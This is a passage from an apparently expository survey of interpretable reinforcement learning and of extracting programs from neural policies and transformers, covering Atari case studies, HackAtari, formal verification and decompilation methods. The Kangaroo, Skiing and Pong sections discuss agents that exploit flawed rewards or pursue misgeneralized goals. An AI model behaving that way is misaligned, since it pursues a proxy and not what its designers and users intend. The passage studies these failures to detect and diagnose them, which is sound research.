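INTERPRETER, the method that turns trees into Python, gave a different picture of Pong. Kohler and colleagues print a program whose decisions depend mainly on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball. The enemy's height appears in only one of its six tests, which applies when the ball is towards the enemy's side of the screen:

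```
if Ball.x <= 0.05:
    if Enemy.y <= 0.25: LEFT
    else:               RIGHT
```

LEFT and RIGHT are the Atari controls that move the paddle down and up, and the positions are rescaled. This program mostly uses the ball, whereas SCoBots' tree mostly used the enemy paddle. The two had different teachers, features and tree-fitting methods, any of which could explain the contrast.

Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` and changed nothing else. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and its score no longer dropped when the enemy froze. The edit repaired the program without retraining. It also showed that the original test caused the program's trouble with the frozen enemy, since nothing else had changed. Nobody could do the same to the network by changing one weight. But the edit was made only to the program, so it does not show that the network has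 a corresponding weakness, and it did not improve the network's play.

In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine, and the game's manual says to rescue as many divers as possible. Kohler and colleagues describe the reward as ill-defined because it pays for killing enemies and not for each diver saved. Their program collected divers but did not bring them back to the surface. They added one line at the top of it:

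```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

With the edit, the share of cases in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The edit deliberately changed what the program pursued. It made the program better at the game as the manual describes it, but a less accurate description of the network it came from. Anyone who keeps an extracted program as an explanation should therefore keep the unedited version too.

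Kohler and colleagues made another edit in Tennis, this time to improve skill rather than change a goal. A single small program could not match the teacher, partly because the player has to play from both ends of the court. They extracted a 32-node program for each end and joined the two with a check for which player was higher on the screen. The combination scored better than single programs of 32 or 64 nodes.

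### Kangaroo: a fault in the reward

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys also earns points, and Delfosse and colleagues note that an agent can earn more reward by fighting them than by climbing. Their unguided SCoBots stayed near the bottom and fought, and the tree's rules showed this behavior.

Kohler and colleagues found much the same with their own agents. The joey was not among the most important features in their Kangaroo program, and when they watched the game, they saw both the network and the program fighting monkeys. This observation compares a program with its own teacher, though only informally and in the ordinary game. The rules were not essential here, since anyone watching the agent play could see what it was doing.

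The Kangaroo agents learned to do what the reward encouraged, but the reward was a poor match for what the game's designers intended, whereas in CoinRun the reward was right and the agents learned something else. Distillation is well suited to preserving an objective like Kangaroo's. An agent that fights monkeys for points has high values in the states where it fights, so VIPER's weights emphasise those states, and choosing programs by return favours those that fight well. The difficulties described earlier for value-based weights arise when the network pursues something that the training reward does not encourage.

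To redirect the agents, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward that they say is based on the distance to the joey. The guided agents completed the level every time. Their average game score also rose from 2,777 to 4,050, so the unguided agents had not been earning as much as they could.

However, the code for the extra reward doesn't refer to the joey. It rewards the kangaroo for walking left on some floors and right on the others, and gives a smaller reward for moving up. These directions follow the route to the joey in the standard level. If someone moved the joey, an agent trained this way might well keep following the old route, much as CoinRun agents run past a misplaced coin.

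An extra reward can easily go wrong, as it did in Skiing. The researchers wanted the agent to ski between pairs of flags, so they first rewarded it based on its horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so they had to add a reward for speed.

### HackAtari: the same kind of test in many games

Blüml and colleagues turned the Pong experiment into a general test called HackAtari. The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari changes the console's memory while a game runs. To freeze the enemy in Pong, for example, it reads the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, overwrites the enemy's height with the previous height. HackAtari has more than 200 variations of 33 games.

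The researchers tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games, focusing on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. Failure in an easier game suggests that the agent learned something other than the intended skill, whereas failure in a harder game may be due to the added difficulty.

To check that the variations really were easier, they recruited people online and analysed results from 128 of them. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and a variation of it for 15 minutes each. Scores rose on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, and the rise was large in 11 of those. Scores fell slightly in BankHeist, where the variation adds police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze.

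The agents mostly did worse. IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other pixel-based agents lost even more. These are some of the scores before and after the change:

| Variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, enemy frozen | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
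| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |

SCoBots' trees had the smallest overall drop of any agent, about 20%, and lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games. An agent that works from a list of objects is hardly affected when an object changes colour. But most changes to the gameplay hurt the object-based agents badly, so working from named objects did not give them the intended understanding of the games.

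Blüml and colleagues attribute the drops to shortcuts, but the table probably includes several kinds of failure. In Boxing, the agents almost certainly failed to recognise the player, because a PPO agent given simple object masks instead of the original pixels scored 96 both before and after the colour change. In Kangaroo, the variation removes the monkeys that the agents had learned to punch for points, so one would expect a score of zero from an agent that had learned its training reward well and had never needed to climb.

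Seaquest is harder to interpret. People averaged 12,192 points with the enemies gone, so players can evidently score without killing enemies, probably by rescuing divers. If so, the reward is less badly designed than Kohler and colleagues suggest, and their agents may have failed to discover that bringing divers to the surface could earn points.

The contrast between people and agents is also somewhat exaggerated. The researchers chose the 15 variations for the human study partly because most agents did worse on them. Some of the other variations helped the agents. In the shooting game StarGunner, for example, DQN's score rose from about 59,000 to 235,000 when the flying enemies stood still. People always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and the instruction page for Freeway told them all the cars were stopped. In Pong, people still lost heavily to the frozen enemy,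 while IMPALA beat it. The study is good evidence that agents are fragile, but weaker evidence about how easily people adapt.

Blüml and colleagues report how the SCoBots trees scored on the altered games, but not how the networks they were distilled from scored. The trees may have inherited their robustness from those networks, or they may be more robust than the networks. In that case, they would play the altered games better but be a poor guide to how the networks behave in them.

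### Wrong objective or wrong cue?

Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong agents' reliance on the enemy paddle as goal misalignment and compare it to CoinRun. Blüml and colleagues describe agents that choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. These similar descriptions lead to different predictions.

A policy's objective is its target, and a cue is information it uses to locate that target. Someone who tells the time by when a neighbour leaves for work will be late when the neighbour goes on holiday, but still wants to be punctual. The Pong agent may similarly be trying to return the ball, using the enemy's paddle to estimate where the ball is. Or its objective may be to keep its paddle level with the enemy's, regardless of where the ball is.

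The agents' failure counts as goal misgeneralization only if they were behaving capably when they failed, as in CoinRun. The Pong results consist of scores, and we can't tell from a very low score whether the paddle wandered about or followed the enemy precisely. The hidden-enemy game can't settle this because it has no visible enemy paddle to follow. Recording the position of the agent's paddle in the frozen-enemy game could. If the paddle moved promptly to the frozen enemy's height and stayed there, the agent would be following the enemy capably.

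Even that result would fit both an agent that wants to match the enemy and one that wants to return the ball but wrongly treats the enemy's height as the ball's. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between rewards and planners.

The structure of a program can make one description more plausible. Most of the tests in Kohler and colleagues' Pong program involve the ball, and only one situation involves checking the enemy, so it is natural to read it as a program for returning the ball that contains one bad cue. The success of their edit is weaker evidence for this reading, because replacing the corner with the coin would also turn the corner rule into the coin rule, even though the corner rule's objective really was wrong. SCoBots' tree relied mainly on the distance between the paddles, so "keep level with the enemy" is a more plausible description of that tree.

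On balance, "wrong cue for the right objective" describes Pong better. The agents showed no recognisable skill at pursuing something else, and removing the enemy from the inputs was enough to produce good play with the original reward. This makes Pong less worrying than CoinRun or Kangaroo, because a policy with a bad cue is likely to fail at everything once the cue becomes unreliable, which makes the problem visible. The Kangaroo agents kept fighting monkeys skilfully and scoring points, so the score alone would not have revealed the problem.

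## Reading an objective out of code, and proving properties of it

The researchers could spot the odd rule in the Pong tree because they already knew that a good player watches the ball. The tree contained no statement of the player's objective. Most extracted programs likewise list only which action to take in which situation, so a reader has to work out the objective by combining those rules with knowledge of what the actions do.

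### One program, two opposite effects

The following program controls a valve on a water tank:

```
if level > 6:   open
elif rain > 2:  open
else:           close
```

A reader can correctly predict every action the program takes without knowing which way water flows through the valve. Suppose the tank holds 10 units of water, rain of 3 adds 3 units an hour, and an open valve moves 4 units an hour. At a level of 5 with rain of 3, the program opens the valve. If the valve is an outlet, the level after an hour is 5 + 3 − 4 = 4, and the program appears to prevent floods. If the valve lets in water from a river, the total is 5 + 3 + 4 = 12, so the tank overflows and the program appears to cause floods.

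Even if we know that the valve is an outlet, the program's objective could be, for example, to protect the tank or to send water to farms downstream whenever there is plenty. These objectives conflict when the farms are already flooded, but the program has no input for the state of the farms, so we can't tell from its rules which one the teacher was pursuing.

### Simulatability and program size

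Researchers often judge a policy's readability by how easily a person could work through it by hand, a property the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton calls *simulatability*. It covers both the effort of working out a single action and the effort of reading the whole policy. Because studies with human readers are expensive, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) uses the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the first and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the second.

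Both measurements depend on how the policy is written, since one library call can hide thousands of multiplications. The researchers therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python that spells out every operation in order. Without this step, policies of the same kind got nearly the same values regardless of how many parameters they had.

They distilled neural networks into roughly 40,000 smaller policies, including linear formulas, decision trees and small neural networks. The two proxies for readability, running time and size, rise together for linear formulas and neural networks, because the computer performs every operation for each decision. A tree can grow much larger without running much longer, because each decision follows only one path. For example, a balanced tree with 128 leaves has 127 tests but uses only seven to reach an action. Trees therefore came out as easier to follow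 than neural networks when measured by running time, but a neural network could come out as more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

These results agree with earlier studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations, but nobody read the 40,000 policies. The proxies also carry no information about objectives. For example, the tank program has the same size and running time whether the valve is an inlet or an outlet.

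### Studies with human readers

In the INTERPRETER paper, Kohler and colleagues showed 19 machine-learning practitioners four policies for Pong. One was a Python program from INTERPRETER, and the others used SCoBots' rules, first-order logic and polynomial equations. The practitioners rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could tell which features mattered, follow the choice of action, check that the agent acted for the right reasons, and correct the policy. INTERPRETER's program scored highest on all four criteria.

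These ratings record impressions, because participants were told they didn't have to read the policies carefully and the questionnaire didn't require them to predict an action. It also stated the agent's goal, which was to touch the ball and return it past the enemy, so their answers can't show whether they could have found the goal in the code. A harder test would have been to ask whether any rule looked suspicious.

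In the SILVER and ReShap studies, participants worked out which action a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man would choose in each of four game states. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning for SILVER, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 people for ReShap. The researchers recorded participants' answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The ReShap paper presents the results as charts, without stating an overall accuracy or an average trust rating. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding, but participants saw only one kind of extracted model, so the task could not measure an improvement over anything else.

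One of the ReShap questions gives feature 12 the value 6,892.5, feature 4 the value 765.0 and feature 2 the value 6,187.5. The tree in the SILVER paper checks whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.3, whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.7 and whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.6. All three answers are yes, so the tree chooses action 7. (The tree printed in the ReShap paper starts with feature 13, for which the questions give no value, so its participants probably saw the earlier tree.)

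A participant can answer this correctly without knowing what feature 12 measures or what action 7 does. Both papers acknowledge that the features, which come from an image-processing network, have no explicit meaning. Perfect answers would show that participants can simulate the tree, but not that they understood what it was pursuing. A trust rating is also hard to interpret when the reader can't judge whether the rules are sensible.

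ReShap's tree for LunarLander would have made a better test, because its features are physical quantities. One path fires the main engine when the lander is descending faster than a small threshold. A reader who knows that this engine pushes upwards can infer that the policy fires it to slow the lander's descent, though slowing the descent is consistent with hovering as well as landing.

None of these three studies asked readers to name the objective.

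### Language models as readers

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* comes closer to such a test, with GPT-4 as the reader. In its simulated rescue on a grid, a medic treats victims and an engineer clears rubble that may hide them. The researchers wrote the agents' rules by hand, so they knew the right answers. Rescue agents prioritize clearing rubble and helping victims, while Search agents explore first. Fixed agents follow a set route and ignore rubble and victims.

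To explain an action, the method translates into words the tests along the relevant path of the agent's distilled tree, then gives them to GPT-4 with a description of the environment and some worked examples. A human expert checked whether each explanation identified the agent's overall strategy and its current goal, such as reaching a particular room. GPT-4 then used its explanation to predict the agent's next action. Each row of the table covers 20 cases.

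| Agent and situation | Strategy identified | Goal identified | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, one move from its goal | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Search, further from its goal | 90% | 25% | 95% |
| Rescue, state that also fits Search | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Search, state that also fits Rescue | 90% | 35% | 90% |

Predicting an agent's action and naming its goal are evidently different skills. When a Rescue agent was about to reach its goal, GPT-4 always named the goal but usually got the next action wrong, because the path contained few rules about what the agent would do afterwards. For Search agents further from their goals, GPT-4 nearly always predicted the action but named the specific goal only a quarter of the time, though it did much better at naming their general strategy. Programmers chose these agents' goals, so GPT-4's answers could be checked against them. The same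 check would be harder for a trained network, which has no known goal to compare the answers with.

In the same paper, 29 people predicted the agent's next action before and after reading an explanation. Their odds of being right were about four times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and their accuracy was not significantly different from that of people who read a human expert's explanations. But they did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to ones GPT-4 wrote from samples of the agent's behaviour. Some participants saw that a sample-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not reliably spot false statements. A plausible account of what an agent is pursuing may therefore satisfy readers even when it is wrong.

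Language models can easily produce such stories from prior knowledge. In states that fit both Rescue and Search, GPT-4 tended to assume the agent was Rescue. With no information about the agent's behaviour, it identified the strategy of Rescue agents 70% of the time and that of Search agents 0% of the time. The score for Search agents stayed at 0% when GPT-4 was given samples of behaviour, but rose to 90% when it was given the decision path. A model can thus appear to understand an agent that behaves as expected, but people most need an explanation when the agent is pursuing something unexpected. Newer models probably follow a decision path more reliably than GPT-4, but they also know more about familiar games.

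The opposite problem arises when the features have no meaning. Qian and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain a path through their Ms. Pac-Man tree in terms of the game. Its output was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This explanation is faithful to the code but only repeats the tests.

A program for a well-known task makes it particularly hard to tell reading from guessing. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, search for programs that schedule jobs on factory machines, with the aim of finishing the last job as early as possible. One of their programs begins:

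```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO
        - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0: MWR
```

The five variables describe the state of the factory. AM, for example, is the share of machines available. MWR is a standard rule that gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If every variable is 0.5, the sum is 0.235, so the program chooses MWR. The arithmetic is easy, but nothing in this line refers to finishing early. A language model that knows the task could state the objective correctly without reading the program.

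One way to check would be to search the same language for a program that makes the schedule as long as possible, then show the model both programs without saying which is which. If the model gave the same objective for both, its explanation would be based on the task, not the code. Even a careful reader might need to run the programs to tell them apart, because their effects depend on the jobs and machines.

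### Proving that a program never loses

Given a program and a mathematical model of its environment, an automated solver can check what happens from every starting state. Bastani and colleagues did this with a toy version of Pong. The player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, the ball bounces off the other three sides, and the game ends when the paddle misses the ball.

They wanted to prove that a small extracted tree never loses if the ball starts in the top half of the screen. If y_t is the ball's height after t steps, it is enough to prove that

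$$y_0 \ge \frac{y_{\max}}{2} \;\Rightarrow\; y_t \ge \frac{y_{\max}}{2} \text{ for some } t \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } \left\lceil \frac{2y_{\max}}{v_{\min}} \right\rceil$$

Here y_max is the height of the screen and v_min is the ball's minimum vertical speed. The time limit is long enough for the ball to travel from the top to the bottom and back. If the ball always returns to the top half, the same argument applies again, so the player never loses. Within each region of the state space, the tree's action is fixed and the ball's motion follows linear equations. Bastani and colleagues could therefore write the claim as a logical formula and give it to Z3, an automated solver.

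Z3 found a counterexample, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers could fix this by adding a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the problem region, or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the player never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

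Adding a test to the program and lengthening the paddle in the game left the network unchanged, so the proof doesn't establish whether the network also misses the ball. The counterexample is more useful for finding out, because anyone can start the network in the same state and see what it does.

Proofs can also help distinguish objectives if the model of the environment is broad enough. On the small board with the coin fixed in the top-right corner, the corner rule and the coin rule would both pass. If the coin can be anywhere, the coin rule succeeds in all 72 placements of counter and coin, while the corner rule fails in 54, and any one of those failures would show that the corner rule isn't pursuing the coin. A solver could find such a failure even if it never came up during extraction.

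However, someone has to think of letting the coin move and state what the program should achieve. Kohler and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether a lunar lander close to the ground could ever push itself downwards. They describe designing queries that cover every risk as an open problem.

### Robustness and stability

Bastani and colleagues also measured how robust their Atari Pong tree was to small changes in its inputs. For a given state, they looked for the largest ε such that changing every feature by less than ε could not change the action. One can compute ε for a tree by measuring the distance to the nearest leaf that gives a different action. In the tank program, the valve is closed when the level is 5.5 and the rain is 1. It would open if the level rose by just over 0.5 or the rain by just over 1, so ε is 0.5.

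The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states in Pong. The researchers also trained a separate network on the same features and checked it with Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks. Four of the states took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth was still unfinished after an hour. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons also reflect differences between the software tools. When they timed only small neural networks, all with the same tool, verification time still grew exponentially with their proxies for network complexity. Trees are probably easier to verify, but the tree's robustness is not direct evidence of its teacher's robustness, because the teacher's decisions may change at different points.

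The stability result is an even clearer example of a proof that doesn't apply to the original network. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that, under their controller, a cart-pole that starts near the balanced position stays near it and settles there. Neither their trained network nor the tree extracted from it had this property, despite the tree's perfect score. They therefore used a different teacher, a controller from classical control theory that was designed to be stable. From it they extracted a three-node tree with linear formulas at its leaves. Using a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion, they proved that this tree was stable in a small region around the balanced position. This was a good way to obtain a stable controller, but the tree they verified no longer described the original network.

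### What it takes to extend a proof to the network

A proof about a program applies to its teacher if the two choose the same action in every state the program can reach. They then follow the same path if they start in the same state and any randomness in the environment is the same. A high agreement score is not enough, as the drone study showed, because a single different action can lead the teacher to states the proof does not cover.

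For continuous actions, a bound on the difference can take the place of exact agreement. Suppose that the network's action is always within δ of the program's in the states the program visits. Suppose also that a change of one unit in the action moves the next state by at most B, and that one step under the network multiplies the distance between two states by at most K. If both policies start in the same state, the distance between them after T steps is at most

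$$B\delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{T-1})$$

With B = 1, δ = 0.01 and T = 50, the bound is about 0.1 in the stable case, K = 0.9, and about 11.6 in the unstable case, K = 1.1. A proof that the program always stays at least 0.2 from danger would therefore show that the network is safe for those 50 steps in the stable case, but in the unstable case the bound is too large to show this.

Sampling can't establish δ, because the bound has to hold in every state the program can visit. Someone would have to verify the network's outputs across all those states, which is much of the work that extracting a program was meant to avoid.

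### Running the program in place of the network

One response is to run the program instead of the network. The proof then applies to the policy in use, as far as the model of the environment is accurate. The program may also run several times faster, as INTERPRETER's programs did.

How much performance is lost in distillation depends on the task. In the 2025 study by Kohler and colleagues, distilled policies nearly always matched the networks on simple control tasks, but on average they performed worse on simulated robots and Atari games. A tree offered the best balance between return and readability in Pong, while in LunarLander the best balance came from a small neural network, which is harder to read as a set of rules. No distilled policy reached the target score in Seaquest.

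Programs built without a neural teacher can avoid some of this loss. Hu and colleagues found that their scheduling programs outperformed both standard rules and neural methods, even when training was limited to 100 episodes. Their search chooses among rules that factories already use, which gives it a strong starting point that many tasks lack.

Once the program runs in place of the network, a correction such as the extra test in toy Pong is an improvement, even though it makes the program less faithful to the network. The program should then be judged by whether it pursues what people want, which readable code doesn't guarantee.

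Replacing the network also does not reveal what the network was pursuing. A developer who keeps training networks the same way and extracting a program from each could end up with a series of safe programs without ever learning that the training tends to produce the wrong goal.

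## Extracting code from a network's internals

To find out what the network itself was pursuing, researchers can derive code from its weights and activations instead of fitting code to its actions. They usually test this code by substituting it for the part of the network it describes and checking whether the network's behaviour changes. So far, most of this work has been on networks that process lists or text, not on policies.

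### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

MIPS, which Michaud, Liao and colleagues introduced in *Opening the AI black box* (2024), turns small recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory, a list of numbers that researchers call the hidden state:

$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here x_i is the current item, h_i is the hidden state and y_i is the output. The functions f and g are small networks themselves. MIPS has five steps:

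1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task with perfect test accuracy.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs, so MIPS converts the set that training happened to find into a standard form. It then rounds any weight that is within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It runs the network on the training data and records the hidden states. If they fall into tight clusters, it treats each cluster as one discrete state and labels it with bits or whole numbers.
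4. It lists which state and output follow from each combination of state and input, then searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the list.
5. It inserts the formulas into a Python loop.

One task was to add two binary numbers digit by digit. The roughly 10,000 recorded hidden states formed four clusters, which is enough for two bits. MIPS tried all 24 ways of labelling the clusters and kept the one that gave the shortest program. The core of the program is:

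```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The variables c and d are the current digits of the two numbers, a is the digit of the sum and b is the carry. The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. A program fitted to the network's outputs might contain the same formulas, but MIPS also shows where the network stores the carry, because it found b by clustering the network's hidden states.

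The second step, simplification, makes the program much easier to read. For a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list, MIPS without the simplification gave a program whose variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and change by rules such as "a becomes −b + c + 190". With the simplification, the five variables hold the last five numbers, and the program adds them. Both programs compute the same sums, but only the second has variables with an obvious meaning. Even an exact translation of a network therefore depends on a choice of which quantities to use as variables.

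Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced a perfect program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. MIPS failed mainly in two ways. In some networks, noise put a few wrong integers in the lookup table, so no simple formula fitted it, although a person could sometimes guess the rule. Other networks did not use discrete states. For example, the networks that found the most frequent number in a list tracked it with continuous quantities.

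Michaud and colleagues also kept only the 62 tasks that the networks had learned perfectly. This was reasonable because they wanted to know whether a learned algorithm could be extracted, but it left the benchmark with no network that had learned something other than the intended task. The score therefore doesn't measure how well MIPS would expose a wrong objective.

### Programs for attention heads

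MIPS works on whole networks, which limits it to small ones. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead wrote programs for single parts of much larger networks. They studied transformer language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which each determine how much every token draws on other tokens. For a text of n tokens, a head's attention pattern is an n × n table of weights in which each row sums to 1.

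Hayes and colleagues recorded each head's patterns on simple stories. They sent a summary of the strongest weights to another language model, mainly Claude Sonnet 4, and asked for a Python function that would predict the pattern from the text alone. They scored the function, showed the model the examples it predicted best and worst, asked for one revision, and kept whichever version did better on held-out text. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

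The score is the overlap between the real pattern A and the predicted pattern Â:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and the program predicts 0.6 and 0.4, the overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%. Hayes and colleagues then compared each head with the whole library of programs for its model and chose the best match. The average overlap was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% and 67% for the first two. Random and uniform patterns scored much lower. However, many heads attend mainly to the first token, and none of the baselines did, so it is unclear how much of the overlap a very simple program would achieve.

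In the substitution test, the researchers replaced heads' attention patterns with the programs' predictions, starting with the best-fitting heads. The heads' weights still determined what information they copied from the tokens they attended to. When programs replaced 25% of the heads, perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose by as little as 16% on average across the three models. Replacing 30–40% of heads did not significantly reduce accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

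These results depend on how much the replaced heads were contributing, so Hayes and colleagues also tested deleting the same heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, deleting heads raised perplexity more than replacing them with programs at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the choice made no difference until about a quarter of the heads were replaced or deleted. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same accuracy for up to about half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the programs almost completely capture the role of up to 30–40% of heads, but the benchmark results for GPT-2 and TinyLlama are much the same when most of those heads are deleted instead. The perplexity results are better evidence that the programs reproduce some of what the heads do.

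Replacing heads with programs from the wrong functional category did far more damage than deleting them. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% with fewer than a tenth of the heads replaced. A substitution test can therefore rule out a badly wrong program, but a program can also pass because the part it replaces hardly matters.

### A good fit from a program for another head

For 95.8% of GPT-2's 144 heads, the best-fitting program in the library was one that the language model had written for a different head. Only six heads were fitted best by their own program. In TinyLlama the figure was 99.9%, or all but one of its 704 heads. If a head's own program had no advantage over the others, we would expect it to fit best for about one head per model.

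Switching to the best program raised the average overlap from 46% to 61% in GPT-2 and from 28% to 67% in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues take this as a sign that some programs are general enough to describe many heads. That is plausible, since many heads behave alike. But it also means that a program can fit a head well without having been derived from it. With hundreds of candidates, one may match a head's pattern on simple stories for reasons unrelated to how the head produces that pattern.

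The programs also differ from the heads in their inputs, since a program works from the raw text and may call a grammar parser, whereas a head compares vectors computed by earlier layers. The method scores only the patterns they produce, so a high overlap does not show that the program and the head compute them the same way. The method is in effect distillation applied to one part of a network, and it carries the same risk that the program and the head will diverge on unfamiliar text.

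### Tests with a known answer

An explanation of a trained network is hard to judge when nobody knows the right one. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by compiling a known program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes an ordinary network layer, and one that gathers information from several tokens becomes an attention head.

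One example program computes the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a c x", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, one layer marks which tokens are x, and an attention head then averages the marks. Each quantity has its own place in the network's activations, so a researcher can check whether an interpretability method finds it.

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to translate transformer weights back into code. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr and trained the decompiler on the pairs of weights and programs. The decompiler reproduced the source exactly for 26% of 1,000 new programs. Its output was functionally equivalent to the source for 73%, including the exact matches, so nearly half of its answers behaved correctly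 but contained different code. In one of these, it replaced "the absolute value of x" with "x if x is positive, otherwise 0", which is equivalent when x is never negative.

The training programs had the same ambiguity. In a sample of them, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program on all 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were exact duplicates. Thurnherr and Riesen add that different programs may even compile to identical weights, in which case no decompiler could tell which program the weights came from.

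Compiled weights are mostly zeros, while trained weights are dense and unstructured, so success on compiled weights is weak evidence that a method will work on trained ones. Researchers have since tried to make the test more realistic. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes 86 RASP programs with compiled transformers and a way to convert such transformers into ones whose weights resemble trained weights.

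### Decompiling ordinary trained transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recovered programs from small transformers they had trained in the normal way. They first rewrote each whole network as a program in a variant of RASP. This rewriting is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced with linear ones, but the resulting program is enormous. They then removed every piece that barely affected the output, and replaced the remaining tables of numbers with simple named operations where they could.

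A four-layer network for finding the most frequent character in a string was translated into a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning cut to three. The short program counts how often each character occurs and outputs the one with the highest count. A one-layer network for the same task yielded a 56-line program, which pruning also cut to three lines.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. They trained the networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens but pruned and tested the programs on inputs of up to 150. Including longer inputs makes this a better test than using only familiar ones, which hid the failures of simplified networks in the bracket experiments by Friedman and colleagues.

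The method worked almost exclusively on networks that handled the longer inputs correctly. It recovered programs for the eight algorithmic tasks on which networks generalised and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed on all six tasks where the networks did not generalise. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks rely on a complicated mix of heuristics that no short program can express.

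That pattern is encouraging for understanding networks that work, but less so for investigating ones that go wrong. If a network fails in unfamiliar environments because of tangled heuristics, this approach may produce no program. It might work better on a network with a simple wrong objective, since a rule like "move right" is a short program. The study did not test such a case.

### Many explanations of one small network

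More than one program may pass the same substitution test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for each of the two input pairs that give 1.

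The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could reproduce its answers on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and each could be read as a logic circuit in about 536 consistent ways on average. They then ran a stricter test on two different candidate algorithms. They took the value of an intermediate step from one input, inserted it while the network processed another, and made the same change in the candidate algorithm. The outputs had to match every time. Both algorithms passed, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways.

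Across many such networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one valid circuit. Larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several logic tasks at once had fewer, at least up to four tasks. This suggests that richer behaviour narrows the possibilities and that XOR, with only four input combinations, is an extreme case. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

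They acknowledge that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, since any explanation that passes the tests will do. It matters more for claims about goals. If two programs pass equally well and only one contains a variable for the coin, the tests give no reason to believe that the network represents the coin.

### A network that seeks cheese or a corner

Some researchers look inside a policy for its target without trying to write a complete program. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right, but Mini and colleagues tested the network with the cheese anywhere in the maze.

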